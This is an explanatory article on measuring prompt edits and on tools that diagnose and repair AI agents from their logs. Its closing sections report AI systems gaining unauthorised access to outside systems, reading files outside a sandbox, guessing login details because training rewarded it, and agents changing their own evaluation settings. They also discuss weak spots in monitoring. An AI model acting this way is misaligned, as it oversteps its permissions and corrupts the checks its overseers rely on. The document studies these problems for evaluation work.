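A fair comparison runs the old and new prompts on the same cases and counts the cases where the outcome changes. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) did this for nine combinations of benchmark and model. On a legal task with 49 test cases, an edited prompt fixed 8 answers and broke 9. Accuracy fell by only 2 points, even though more than a third of the outcomes changed.

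The counts can also be used to test whether an edit made a real difference. If it didn't, each changed case was equally likely to improve or get worse, like a coin toss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which used prompt optimisation on a checker of clinical notes, reports an edit that won 8 cases and lost 3. Eleven coin tosses give a split at least that uneven 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the edit helped. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's comparisons, an edit fixed 12 cases and broke 2, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time.

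A paired test removes the noise from some cases being harder than others, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best of many prompts. The final comparison therefore needs cases that the search has never used. In the clinical study, gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations disappeared on 47 held-out ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 development cases and differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out cases. A real improvement can also be smaller than it first appears. Over 17 searches, Mitra and Mahmud found an average gain of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases.

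Held-out cases must also be different enough from the training cases. If the shop writes 50 variations of one late-return conversation and splits them at random, the held-out half will mostly repeat cases the search has already used, so all 50 should go on the same side of the split. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the agent's score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks that shared no topic with the ones GEPA had used, which is unusually good evidence that an improved prompt generalises.

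A held-out set is no longer a fair test if any feedback from it is used to improve the prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately let the optimiser see test cases, accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them. Checking the held-out score after every edit and keeping the prompt with the highest score also leaks information, but more slowly. The clinical team measured its starting prompt in advance, ran the chosen prompt on the held-out set once, and released a new prompt only if it scored higher than the starting prompt on that set.

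An edit can also raise the average score while causing a serious new failure, so the shop should rerun its regression tests after each one. Everyone can see these tests beforehand, because they check that known behaviour still works and aren't used to estimate accuracy on new conversations.

Even text that seems irrelevant can make a prompt work less well. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that lowered scores. Adding facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a maths prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. With the additions, the model ended most responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. Ordinary edits won't usually do this much damage, but a developer reading the new prompt probably would not have predicted the failure.

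Some changes in results are only random variation. Zhou and Cheng tested the same prompt twice on a science benchmark and got 65.3% and 66.4%, even though each score was an average of three runs. Running the old prompt twice shows how many outcomes change without any edit.

None of these checks helps if the judge rewards the wrong thing. In *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), GEPA optimised a prompt for financial analysis and copied the judge's formatting rules into it, including the exact names of data fields. The edit is useful if other software needs those names. If only the judge checks for them, the edit raises the score without making the output more useful, even on held-out cases, because the same judge grades them.

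### Failures that no prompt edit can repair

Some failures remain under every prompt a team tries. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, 49 of the 120 held-out cases were wrong with the original prompt and all the alternatives. An untried prompt might still fix them, but this result is a good reason to look for fixes outside the prompt.

A better prompt may not be enough if the model lacks the ability to do the task. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for spotting invented citations. Haiku did better, but Claude Opus 4.7 with an ordinary prompt still caught far more of them at a similar rate of false alarms. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) compared diagnosed failures with the changes in score after each prompt edit. Scores often rose after edits when the model had chosen the wrong span of text as its answer. Persistent mathematical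 failures often took several revisions and may need other remedies. The comparison can't show that the edits caused the gains.

A prompt also can't supply information that the order tool doesn't show, such as when each pair of boots arrived. If a test's expected answer is wrong, editing the prompt to pass that test will make the assistant worse.

A prompt also can't guarantee how a model will behave. An instruction can make late refunds rare, but with 5,000 conversations a day, some will still happen. If the shop can't accept any, it needs code that checks the delivery date and blocks the refund if it is too late.

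## Complete systems that go from logs to repairs

By late 2026, several systems could read an agent's logs, name its recurring problems and propose repairs, so people mainly had to review the results. The AI data company Scale AI published detailed experiments on whether reports from its research system, Insights Generator, lead to better agents. LangSmith Engine, a commercial product from the software company LangChain, works on customers' live agents. It handles more steps than Insights Generator, including writing tests, but LangChain has published little about how well it performs each one.

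### Scouts and investigators

Insights Generator starts with a collection of traces and a broad question about how the agent behaves. An orchestrator, a language model that directs other models, first has scouts each read a sample, typically 50 to 200 traces, and propose patterns to check. The orchestrator then gives each promising pattern to an investigator, which tests it on the whole collection and labels it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Only confirmed patterns go into the report, each with a count, example traces and a suggested fix.

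At the shoe shop, a scout might notice a few refunds that the assistant paid without looking up the delivery date. An investigator would then have a cheap model read every refund conversation and record whether the lookup happened. This adds a column to a table of conversations, and ordinary code can compare it with the outcomes. The pattern is worth reporting if the assistant skipped the lookup in 70% of bad refunds and 10% of good ones, but if the rate is 70% for both, the habit doesn't explain why some refunds go wrong.

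Even a clear difference doesn't prove a cause, because nobody reruns the agent with the lookup added. The investigators' instructions also let them use a large sample instead of every trace, and suggest 50 to 100 traces for the closer comparisons.

Some patterns are visible only across many traces. Manglik and colleagues describe 17 spreadsheet tasks in which the agent turned on the same Excel setting to solve a problem, and failed every time. In any one trace, turning on the setting looks like a reasonable attempt. Skipped steps are harder to find because they leave no text to search for. The scouts' instructions are to imagine what the trace would contain if the agent had taken the step, search for that, and compare the traces that have it with those that don't.

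Some of the counts in the reports can be checked against the logs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, one finding was that 94 of 112 wrong answers involving Python came from code that ran without errors but modelled the problem incorrectly. Manglik and colleagues could confirm the 112, but the 94 depends on a model's judgement. They also had a model check findings from all the systems they tested against the traces cited as evidence, and it rated about 82% of the findings as fully supported.

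### Two groups of engineers

The main experiment measured whether a report helps people improve an agent. Twelve professional engineers had an hour and a half to improve the scaffold of an agent for SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark in which the agent edits Excel workbooks and code compares the cells with the expected values. They could use coding assistants. Six received a report from Insights Generator, and the other six received one from the coding agent Claude Code, which also used scouts and investigators but had no shared table of traces. The engineers didn't know which system had produced their report.

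The researchers ran each engineer's scaffold three times on 100 held-out tasks. The average pass rate was 57.4% with the Insights Generator report and 43.2% with the Claude Code report, compared with 27.0% for the unmodified scaffold. If the two reports were equally useful, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 24.8 percentage points. Because everyone in a group had the same report, the study compares only two reports, and another run of either system might have produced a better or worse one.

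The gain over the unmodified scaffold is harder to interpret. Every group had a report, so the study can't show how much the engineers would have improved the scaffold without one. The paper also leaves unclear which model produced the 27.0%. A note to the results describes a scaffold running on GPT-5.2, but according to the appendix, the engineers' versions ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the starting pass rate was 44% on 50 development tasks. If the 27.0% came from GPT-5.2, part of the 30.4-point gain comes from the change of model. That change wouldn't affect the comparison between the two groups.

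A second study used APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long office tasks in law, investment banking and consulting. Sixteen engineers each had two hours to modify the scaffold. The average score was 20.49% (29.5 of 144 tasks) with Insights Generator's report and 18.40% (26.5 tasks) with Claude Code's (p = 0.053). The unmodified scaffold scored 19.44% (28 tasks).

The figure of 28 comes from a single run. In another of the paper's experiments, the unmodified scaffold averaged 30.8 tasks over five runs, more than either group of engineers achieved. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the engineers improved this agent with either report.

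### How much of the gain needed no diagnosis

Manglik and colleagues also took people out of the process. In each round, Claude Code edited the scaffold, the new version ran on training tasks, and the analysis system wrote a fresh report for the next edit. The loop stopped when the score on a separate validation set no longer improved. The version with the best validation score then gave the final result on held-out tasks. These are the pass rates on SpreadsheetBench:

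| What the coding agent received | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator reports | 0.80 | 0.879 | 0.84 |
| Reports from a recursive language model | 0.79 | 0.818 | 0.80 |
| Claude Code reports | 0.76 | 0.818 | 0.79 |
| Raw traces, no report | not run | 0.828 | |
| No traces and no report | 0.80 | 0.758 | 0.78 |

(A recursive language model analyses a large collection by calling itself on parts of it.)

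The unmodified scaffold scored between 0.41 and 0.44. A coding agent that saw only the scaffold's source code therefore improved the score about 85% as much as it did with Insights Generator's reports. The scaffold probably had flaws that a strong coding model could spot or guess from the code. For example, the agent running in the scaffold often wrote formulas into cells in a way that stored them as plain text, and the first report linked this to 84% of the failures.

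The remaining advantage comes entirely from the second trial, as the two scores were equal in the first. In the second trial, reports from Insights Generator scored 0.121 higher than no information. Raw traces alone scored 0.070 higher, slightly better than the reports from the other systems. The advantage of Insights Generator over raw traces was therefore 0.051, measured once. This partly agrees with the *Meta-Harness* experiment, where a coding agent did much better with full traces than with summaries. A good report may do better than raw traces, but an average one may not be worth paying for.

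Diagnosis might also prevent harmful edits. In the first trial, the coding agent without traces or a report reached 0.80 after one round. It then added an instruction to write a best estimate rather than leave a cell empty, and the score fell to 0.58. Some cells in the benchmark are supposed to be empty, and filling them in accounted for 12 of the 13 tasks that the new version broke.

When Scale AI announced the system in June, Manglik and colleagues presented this as an example of a coding agent inventing its own priorities when it has no analysis to work from. But the validation score fell from 0.72 to 0.56, so the loop kept the earlier version. Ordinary test cases were enough to reject the edit without anyone diagnosing the problem.

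### When validation doesn't identify the best version

On APEX-Agents, this safeguard worked poorly. A version's validation score said little about its held-out score (the correlation was 0.25, compared with more than 0.9 on SpreadsheetBench). Manglik and colleagues therefore emphasise the best held-out score from any round, which they describe as an upper bound. The difference is large, as these numbers of solved tasks out of 144 show:

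| What the coding agent received | Version chosen by validation | Best version on held-out tasks | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator reports | 28 | 42 | 7 |
| Reports from a recursive language model | 30 | 32 | 4 |
| Claude Code reports | 23 | 32 | 4 |
| Raw traces, no report | 39 | 39 | 2 |
| No traces and no report | 35 | 35 | 3 |

A team using this loop wouldn't know the held-out scores, so it would have to choose a version by its validation score. The chosen version would have solved 28 held-out tasks with Insights Generator's reports and 39 with raw traces, compared with an average of 30.8 for the unmodified scaffold. This is a poor result for the reports, but it isn't strong evidence for raw traces, because each row is a single trial.

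The score of 42 is also higher because there were more rounds to choose from. Individual runs of the unmodified scaffold varied with a standard deviation of about 2.6 tasks, and the best of seven such runs would have solved about 34 tasks on average. Since 42 is well above that, one of the seven versions probably was better than the unmodified scaffold, but it couldn't be identified from the validation set.

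The score of 42 also required an unlimited budget. When spending per report was capped at $10, $25 or $50, Insights Generator's best scores were 33, 34 and 34. The other two analysis systems scored between 27 and 35 under the same caps, and none of the results was clearly different from the unmodified scaffold's score. At $10 and $25, the money ran out before any investigator started work, so the reports contained only the scouts' untested patterns. Nearly a fifth of the traces cited in the $10 reports didn't exist.

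Without a cap, each report on APEX-Agents cost about $174, so analysis alone cost roughly $1,200 over seven rounds. Reports on agents with shorter traces cost less, about $17 for SpreadsheetBench and $71 for Humanity's Last Exam. Running Insights Generator on the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash instead of Claude Opus 4.6 reduced these costs to between $8 and $19. In one trial on SpreadsheetBench, the cheaper reports led to a score of 0.828, about the same as the score with the more expensive ones.

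### Can readers recognise a good report?

Reading sample reports would be a much easier way for a team to choose between analysis tools than repeating these experiments. To test this approach, Manglik and colleagues asked twelve experts to rate 23 findings from one Insights Generator report and one Claude Code report. The experts rated correctness, depth, evidence and usefulness from 1 to 5, and the averages for the two reports were almost the same, at 4.25 and 4.22.

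They also agreed very little about individual findings. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10. The formula is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

On a rating scale, a three-point difference counts as more disagreement than a one-point difference. Alpha is 1 if everyone gives each finding the same score, and about 0 if the scores for a finding are no closer together than scores picked at random from all the ratings. With an alpha of 0.10, the experts' disagreement was 90% of the chance level. This may be partly because most findings scored highly, which left few real differences to detect. One engineer's opinion of a finding would be a poor guide to what others think of it, but averaging twelve opinions gave more stable scores, with a reliability of 0.60 out of 1.

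The results were clearer with LLM judges. When they compared whole reports from different systems, Insights Generator won 76.0% of its comparisons on SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and the next-best system won 60.7%. The judges and the systems they judged all ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 ranked the reports in nearly the same order.

Those preferences seem to depend partly on length. Manglik and colleagues removed the findings that a model had marked as unsupported by the cited traces. The judges preferred the original report to the shortened one in 13 of 16 direct comparisons.

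A high score from a judge also didn't guarantee a useful report. One version of Insights Generator lacked the tool that reads every trace and records its features. In this version's report, 18.2% of the findings cited traces that didn't exist, yet judges using a detailed rubric scored it higher than the full system's report. In the repair loop with a $50 cap, the same version led to 19 solved tasks out of 144, the fewest of all. The comparison is indirect because the judges scored a different report from those in the loop, but it is a good reason to measure what happens after someone acts on a report.

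### How LangSmith Engine finds an issue

LangChain launched Engine in May 2026. *Introducing LangSmith Engine* (Tannyhill, 2026) follows one problem in an imagined customer-support agent. When customers ask about their options for cancelling a subscription, the agent tries to cancel it. The software doesn't crash and the replies arrive at normal speed, so no alarm goes off.

*How We Built LangSmith Engine, Our Agent for Improving Agents* (Shah, 2026) describes how Engine first screens traces for possible problems. A busy agent can produce tens of thousands of traces, too many for a model to read in full. Engine reduces each trace to a skeleton that lists, for each turn, who or what produced it, which tool the agent called, how long it took and how many characters it contained. A small Claude Haiku model checks about 20 skeletons at a time and flags any traces that may contain a problem. It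 can open parts of the full trace if a skeleton looks odd. Engine prioritizes traces with user ratings or scores from an LLM judge, which would help here because customers have complained and existing judges have given the replies failing scores.

The boots refund would be harder to catch because its skeleton looks like that of a correct refund, with a customer's message, an order lookup, a payment and a reply. The customer was also pleased, so there is no complaint. According to LangChain's documentation from December, Engine also looks for wrong answers in traces that seem normal, but the company doesn't say how many of these answers the screening misses.

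The main agent sends investigators to read the flagged traces in full, along with the code of the customer's agent if the customer has connected it. They decide whether the problem is real and which traces belong together. In Tannyhill's example, the result is one issue, "Agent fails to handle subscription cancellation requests accurately". It affects 12% of the week's support sessions and began four days earlier, around the time of a new release. The code suggests that the cause is an ambiguous description of the cancellation tool.

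Engine originally looked for patterns across several traces. By late November, LangChain had changed it so that a single clear failure could become an issue. This should help it catch rare failures, which clustering methods often leave out.

### Fixed categories

Each issue also gets a category from a list that LangChain wrote in advance. Shah gives four examples: leaking personal information, looping, calling a tool with the wrong arguments, and lacking a tool that the agent needs. LangChain used a fixed list so that it could measure how well Engine finds each type of issue before offering that type to customers. Shah adds that output is harder to evaluate and trust when its categories are invented on the spot.

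Insights Generator's scouts, by contrast, are told not to limit themselves to a taxonomy. That suits a one-off investigation, where a surprising finding is valuable and an engineer will read the report closely. A product that scans thousands of agents every day needs categories with measurable error rates, though a fixed list doesn't guarantee repeatable labels.

Engine may miss problems that don't fit its fixed list. For example, a refund that breaks the shoe shop's returns policy doesn't clearly match any of the four categories that Shah names. The shop could describe the problem in its Agent Overview, a file of notes about the agent that Engine reads before each scan and updates afterwards. But someone at the shop would already have to know that the problem was worth looking for.

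### Does the new evaluator flag good traces?

At launch, Engine proposed an evaluator for every issue to detect the same failure in future traces. If the problem is visible in the structure of a trace, such as a repeated tool call, Engine writes a code check. If detecting the problem requires understanding the conversation, Engine writes a prompt for an LLM judge. The cancellation problem would need a judge because the same tool call is right for one customer and wrong for another.

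Engine tests the evaluator before suggesting it. Shah describes a tool that runs the evaluator on the issue's evidence traces and reports whether it caught the failure in each one. If the evaluator missed any, Engine revises it and tries again. The test doesn't check for false alarms, so an evaluator that flagged every conversation about cancellation would catch every evidence trace and pass.

The tool can run on any traces that Engine selects, so it could be tested on good ones, but Shah doesn't mention doing this or measuring false alarms. If an evaluator for a rare failure wrongly flagged 2% of the shoe shop's good conversations, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day. Testing it on a few hundred good conversations first would reveal the high false alarm rate.

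Engine's design has changed since then. In June, LangChain's documentation still listed a custom evaluator for each issue. In the December version, those evaluators are gone and Engine itself adds new traces to an issue when they match the same pattern. False matches are still possible, and LangChain doesn't report how common they are.

### Regression tests from production failures

Engine also turns each evidence trace into a proposed regression test. The test consists of the original input and one or more assertions, which are short statements that a correct response must satisfy. For the cancellation issue, an assertion might be that the agent doesn't cancel the subscription when a customer asks only about the options. Engine doesn't write a complete reference answer, because many replies could be correct.

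One of Shah's examples requires the response to cite a maximum of 4,096 connections, the value that a tool had returned in the original run. The test is easy to grade and hard to pass with a vague answer, but it would become wrong if someone changed the setting. Assertions about behaviour, such as requiring the response to report whatever value the tool returns, would stay valid longer.

The inputs come from real users, so they are realistic. But a model writes the assertions and can get them wrong, just as a test generator can. In Engine, a reviewer therefore decides which proposals go into the test set.

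Shah describes tests made only from evidence of failure, so the reviewer would also need to add conversations in which the customer really wants to cancel.

### A separate agent for repairs

In early versions, Engine's main agent both found the issues and wrote the fixes. Shah reports that it struggled to write reliable fixes when it had to do everything in one pass. LangChain therefore gave the repairs to a second agent, which starts from the finished issue, its traces and the code. For the cancellation problem, this second agent would rewrite the tool's description and open a pull request, a proposed code change that a person can review. Engine never merges its own changes.

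*New in LangSmith Engine* (Saltzgaber and Tannyhill, August 2026) reported that Engine had scanned more than 60 million traces and found more than 20,000 issues, about one for every 3,000 traces, saving customers tens of thousands of hours. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many of the issues were real, how many fixes customers merged, or how often a problem stopped afterwards.

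They also reported that Engine's score on IssueBench, an internal test of finding and grouping issues, had more than doubled since May, and that its fixes scored 25% better on public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. Without the actual scores, we can't tell how good Engine is now. A score that doubled from 10% to 20%, for example, would still leave most issues undetected. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, so a better result there suggests that the repair agent has improved at programming, but is little evidence that it understands a customer's problem.

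### What has shipped since August

Saltzgaber and Tannyhill said the next focus was automatic verification. Engine would run each proposed fix on the customer's test datasets and show the results before anyone decided whether to use it. Part of this was available by late November.

In entries from late September and early October, LangChain's *LangSmith Cloud changelog* (2026) already mentions replaying traces and having a model judge whether an issue is fixed. A later update made Engine replay each of the issue's original runs on a temporary copy of the agent that includes the fix. If Engine can't replay a run, it now gives the reason instead of judging the run. Engine also watches the automated checks on its pull requests and, if its own change fails them, revises the change up to three times.

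Replaying the failed runs with the fix is better than proposing a fix without testing it. But those runs are the failures that led to the fix, so, like the shoe shop's ten observed failures, they can't show whether the fix broke anything else.

Running the fix on a wider dataset would catch many such problems, provided the dataset includes cases that already work. LangChain's documentation from 2 December describes the datasets as a way for customers to verify a fix, and doesn't mention Engine running them automatically. The automatic runs planned in August had apparently not shipped.

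Another new feature shows on each issue's chart when a fix was merged, so customers can see whether the problem stopped. A drop after the merge could have other causes, such as another release on the same day, but the chart comes close to measuring what matters most, which is whether the fix worked. LangChain could combine these charts across customers to report how often its fixes work, but its announcements so far don't include that figure.

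Other companies sell parts of the same process. Langfuse (2026) offers instructions that a developer's coding agent can follow to search traces, set up evaluators and compare an LLM judge's verdicts with known labels. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, records traces of language-model applications and runs ready-made or custom checks on them.

### Which steps have evidence of results

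The best evidence supports diagnosis on a fairly easy benchmark, where engineers did better with one system's report than with another's. There is also good evidence that a coding agent can repair a weak scaffold, though it made most of the improvement without seeing any traces. On the harder office tasks, neither the engineers nor the automatic loop produced an improvement that a team could reliably have identified and used.

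Nobody has published comparable results for turning production failures into tests. Insights Generator doesn't write tests, and Manglik and colleagues leave that to future work. LangChain's Engine does write them, but the results LangChain has released are counts of traces and issues, relative gains on benchmarks and praise from customers. Customers would have to measure on their own agents whether Engine's tests catch returning failures and whether its fixes last.

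## What goes wrong when tools decide what to measure

LangSmith Engine leaves the final decision about each issue, test and repair to a person, but similar software could make those decisions itself. Suppose a tool proposes the shoe shop's "refund errors" category, which mixed two problems. A support manager who has also read some of the conversations can split the category, in which case the tool is assisting a human decision. But the tool is deciding what to measure if its categories automatically become the test set and the shop releases any version that reaches a pass mark the tool has set.

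Requiring a person's approval doesn't always put that person in charge. A manager who approves 40 proposals in ten minutes, knowing only what the tool has shown them, might reject a bad proposal but is unlikely to notice a missing one.

### The case for keeping people in charge

The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an AI system works well depends on what its users need.
2. A tool that reads traces has only part of that information.
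3. When the tool leaves something out, its report doesn't show the gap.
4. Later steps improve whatever the tool chose to measure.

If all four are true, a tool with full control could raise the score while other problems continued, and nobody relying on its reports would know. Someone with independent knowledge of what users need should therefore choose the measures, or at least check them.

In an example from Husain and Shankar on hamel.dev, users keep complaining about "lag", and a language model groups these complaints with other problems under "performance issues". The label is accurate, but the team can no longer see how many complaints are about slow replies, so it doesn't prioritize fixing them.

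The first premise is right but too narrow, because quality also depends on the needs of the business and of other people the system affects. The customer who returned boots after 45 days got what they wanted, but the refund was a failure because it broke the shop's policy. Code can check the needs that are written down, but others become clear only when someone sees the system fail to meet them.

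### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this problem with EvalGen, a tool they built. GPT-4 reads a prompt, suggests criteria for judging the outputs, and writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

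Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The system they tested extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, both wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns.

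People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. When they asked participants whether the final checks matched the participants' own grades, answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8. Participants gave low ratings mainly because they were still unsure of their criteria.

More grading wouldn't always have helped. One participant didn't want the system to extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them code that only checked for the symbol. That suited the second participant, but all the candidate checks for the first were based on the same misreading of the criterion, so EvalGen couldn't have selected a good one whatever grades the participant gave.

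The study is good evidence that a tool can't get every criterion from the prompt. One participant who began by grading some outputs found rules that the prompt didn't contain. But the study also leaves some doubt about human control, because the two people who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have understood the task better, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do.

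It is also unclear whether criteria eventually settle, since each participant had only one short session. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because participants changed their criteria in response to the outputs, and the outputs change whenever a team changes the model or prompt. Later projects also had to revise their failure categories. Harbor-Index's definitions, for example, went through 14 rounds of rewriting.

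Drift can also distort comparisons over time. If the shop's manager relaxes a definition halfway through a set of traces, the measured failure rate falls even though the assistant hasn't changed. Regrading the earlier traces with the new definition avoids this.

### What a tool's report leaves out

People, like tools, see only part of the evidence. A tool that reads only traces misses complaints made by phone, but the manager who takes those calls never hears from customers who gave up. The shop can narrow the gap between the tool and the manager by giving the tool its policies and complaint records.

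Shankar and colleagues found some evidence that human knowledge still helps. They compared EvalGen, where people choose the criteria, with SPADE, a fully automatic tool that chooses its own. They tested both on descriptions of 100 Amazon products. SPADE had grades for all 100 descriptions, while EvalGen had only 16. SPADE produced nine checks that caught 49% of the bad descriptions, and EvalGen produced four that caught 73%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions.

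On a second task, extracting information from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks and the other tool used five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and also graded the outputs, which may have favoured EvalGen. Newer models might also choose better criteria.

The third premise, that omissions leave no trace, has a real example. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. The company found the missing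 set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

A reader could not have known from the figure of 141,000 that transcripts were missing. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

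Developers can make some of a tool's omissions visible by having it list the sources it searched, the complaints it dismissed and the cases it couldn't group. ProbeLLM, for example, reports the share of failures it couldn't cluster. The third premise is therefore partly a criticism of how people build these tools. It still holds for failures that a tool never identified as failures, because the tool can't list them.

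People who check a tool's work often look only at the problems it has flagged. When the EvalGen participants ran their finished checks on all 100 outputs, eight of the nine mainly inspected outputs that had failed a check, which can reveal false alarms. Only one went through the outputs one at a time, which can also reveal bad outputs that passed every check.

### Accepting suggestions too readily

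There is some evidence that reviewers accept suggestions they should reject. EvalGen occasionally proposed an LLM judge for tasks that code does better, such as counting words, and participants usually left the choice unchanged. In a better-known case that Shankar and colleagues cite, MIT researchers posted a paper claiming that GPT-4 could ace the university's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Within hours, critics showed the result was unsound, partly because the researchers had used GPT-4 to grade its own answers.

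But the EvalGen participants removed some of the suggested criteria, added one or two of their own, and dropped criteria for which the tool had found no good check. Seeing how well each check matched their grades helped them make these changes. They may also have been more sceptical than most users, because Shankar and colleagues recruited them with a post asking who was interested in the problem of validating the validators.

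These examples don't show how often a typical reviewer approves a bad category or test. A team could measure this by mixing a few deliberately faulty proposals with the real ones and counting how many of the faulty ones the reviewer accepts.

### How a closed loop raises the score

The fourth premise matters most when one tool finds the failures, writes the tests and approves the repairs. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant has 200 failures a day in its 5,000 conversations. The tool recognises 120 of them, all late refunds. The other 80 are slow replies and valid returns that the assistant refused, for which the tool has no category. It writes tests for late refunds and approves three repairs in turn:

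| Version | Pass rate on the tool's tests | Late refunds per day | Other failures per day | All failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| After repair 1 | 70% | 60 | 85 | 145 |
| After repair 2 | 90% | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| After repair 3 | 98% | 4 | 130 | 134 |

The tool reports a 97% drop in failures, but the real drop is 33%. Each repair makes the assistant more cautious, so it also refuses more valid returns. The third repair does more harm than good, but the tool accepts it because the score rises from 90% to 98%.

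Holding back some of the tool's tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the held-back tests would also be about late refunds and their pass rate would rise too. Using different models to find failures, write tests and approve repairs would help only if the models missed different problems, and models often make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes a flawed measure of this kind. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) People reviewing the training runs noticed that some tasks opened at a login screen without giving the model login details, so the training rewarded guessing them.

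In new test environments without the flaw, Mythos 5.1 still tried to guess login details every time. Earlier Claude models did the same, so this doesn't show how much the flawed tasks in this training run contributed to the guessing. When Anthropic audited all its training environments for computer use, it found that about half rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. It removed those environments from future training until it could improve them.

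The company had checked the environments before using them, but with older models that couldn't find some of the ways to cheat. It also hadn't rechecked older environments after improving its checks. The shop has a similar problem when it changes a definition, because traces graded under the old one need to be checked again.

### Models that help to test themselves

Developers now use their own models throughout evaluation. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers didn't intend) could influence the software meant to measure it. Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals in Opus 4.6 and didn't consider the risk significant, but it warns that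 teams short of time may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

OpenAI has reported that this kind of interference happened in July 2026, when some of its agents changed evaluation settings.

By September, Claude models were carrying out much of Anthropic's broadest test for misaligned behaviour. For each model being tested, an investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scores the transcripts for several dozen kinds of behaviour. In the test of Mythos 5.1, Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it were the investigators, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. People still had an important part in choosing what to measure, since they had written most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios.

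Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in this audit, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together, and languages other than English. It also says that outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught several recent incidents. In one, a partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment for the test, in one of thousands of trials. Now that it knew what to look for, the partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing without anyone noticing.

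Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and had it review a draft of the system card's section on alignment. The model judged the draft accurate but noted some omissions. For example, the draft's list of blind spots left out gaps that staff had already identified, such as thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that these behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test sessions to measure well, which it considers a permanent limit of behavioural testing.

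The results of such tests are used to support larger claims about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and gives its alignment assessment as one reason. Errors in that assessment could therefore weaken the conclusion. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

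*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of this argument in October. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

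Jurkovic and colleagues made their own judgements, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change. A reviewer in this position can find weak arguments and admitted gaps, but is unlikely to find a set of transcripts that the developer has overlooked.

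### The case for giving tools more control

People can read only a small fraction of the material that large developers produce. At one minute each, the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would take one person more than 75 working years to read. For the September system card, the tests generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and experts read hundreds.

People also tire of grading. EvalGen's grading screen had a button labelled "I'm Tired", and some participants stopped after ten grades. Five of the nine participants didn't fully trust their own grades, because some criteria, such as a word limit, are hard for a person to judge but easy for code to check. Experts who rated the findings in Scale AI's reports disagreed about almost everything. People can also generalise too quickly. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people new to writing prompts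 abandoned potentially good ones after a single failure.

Tools can also suggest criteria that people want but hadn't thought of. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. Some patterns appear only when a system compares many traces, like the Excel setting that Insights Generator linked to 17 failed tasks.

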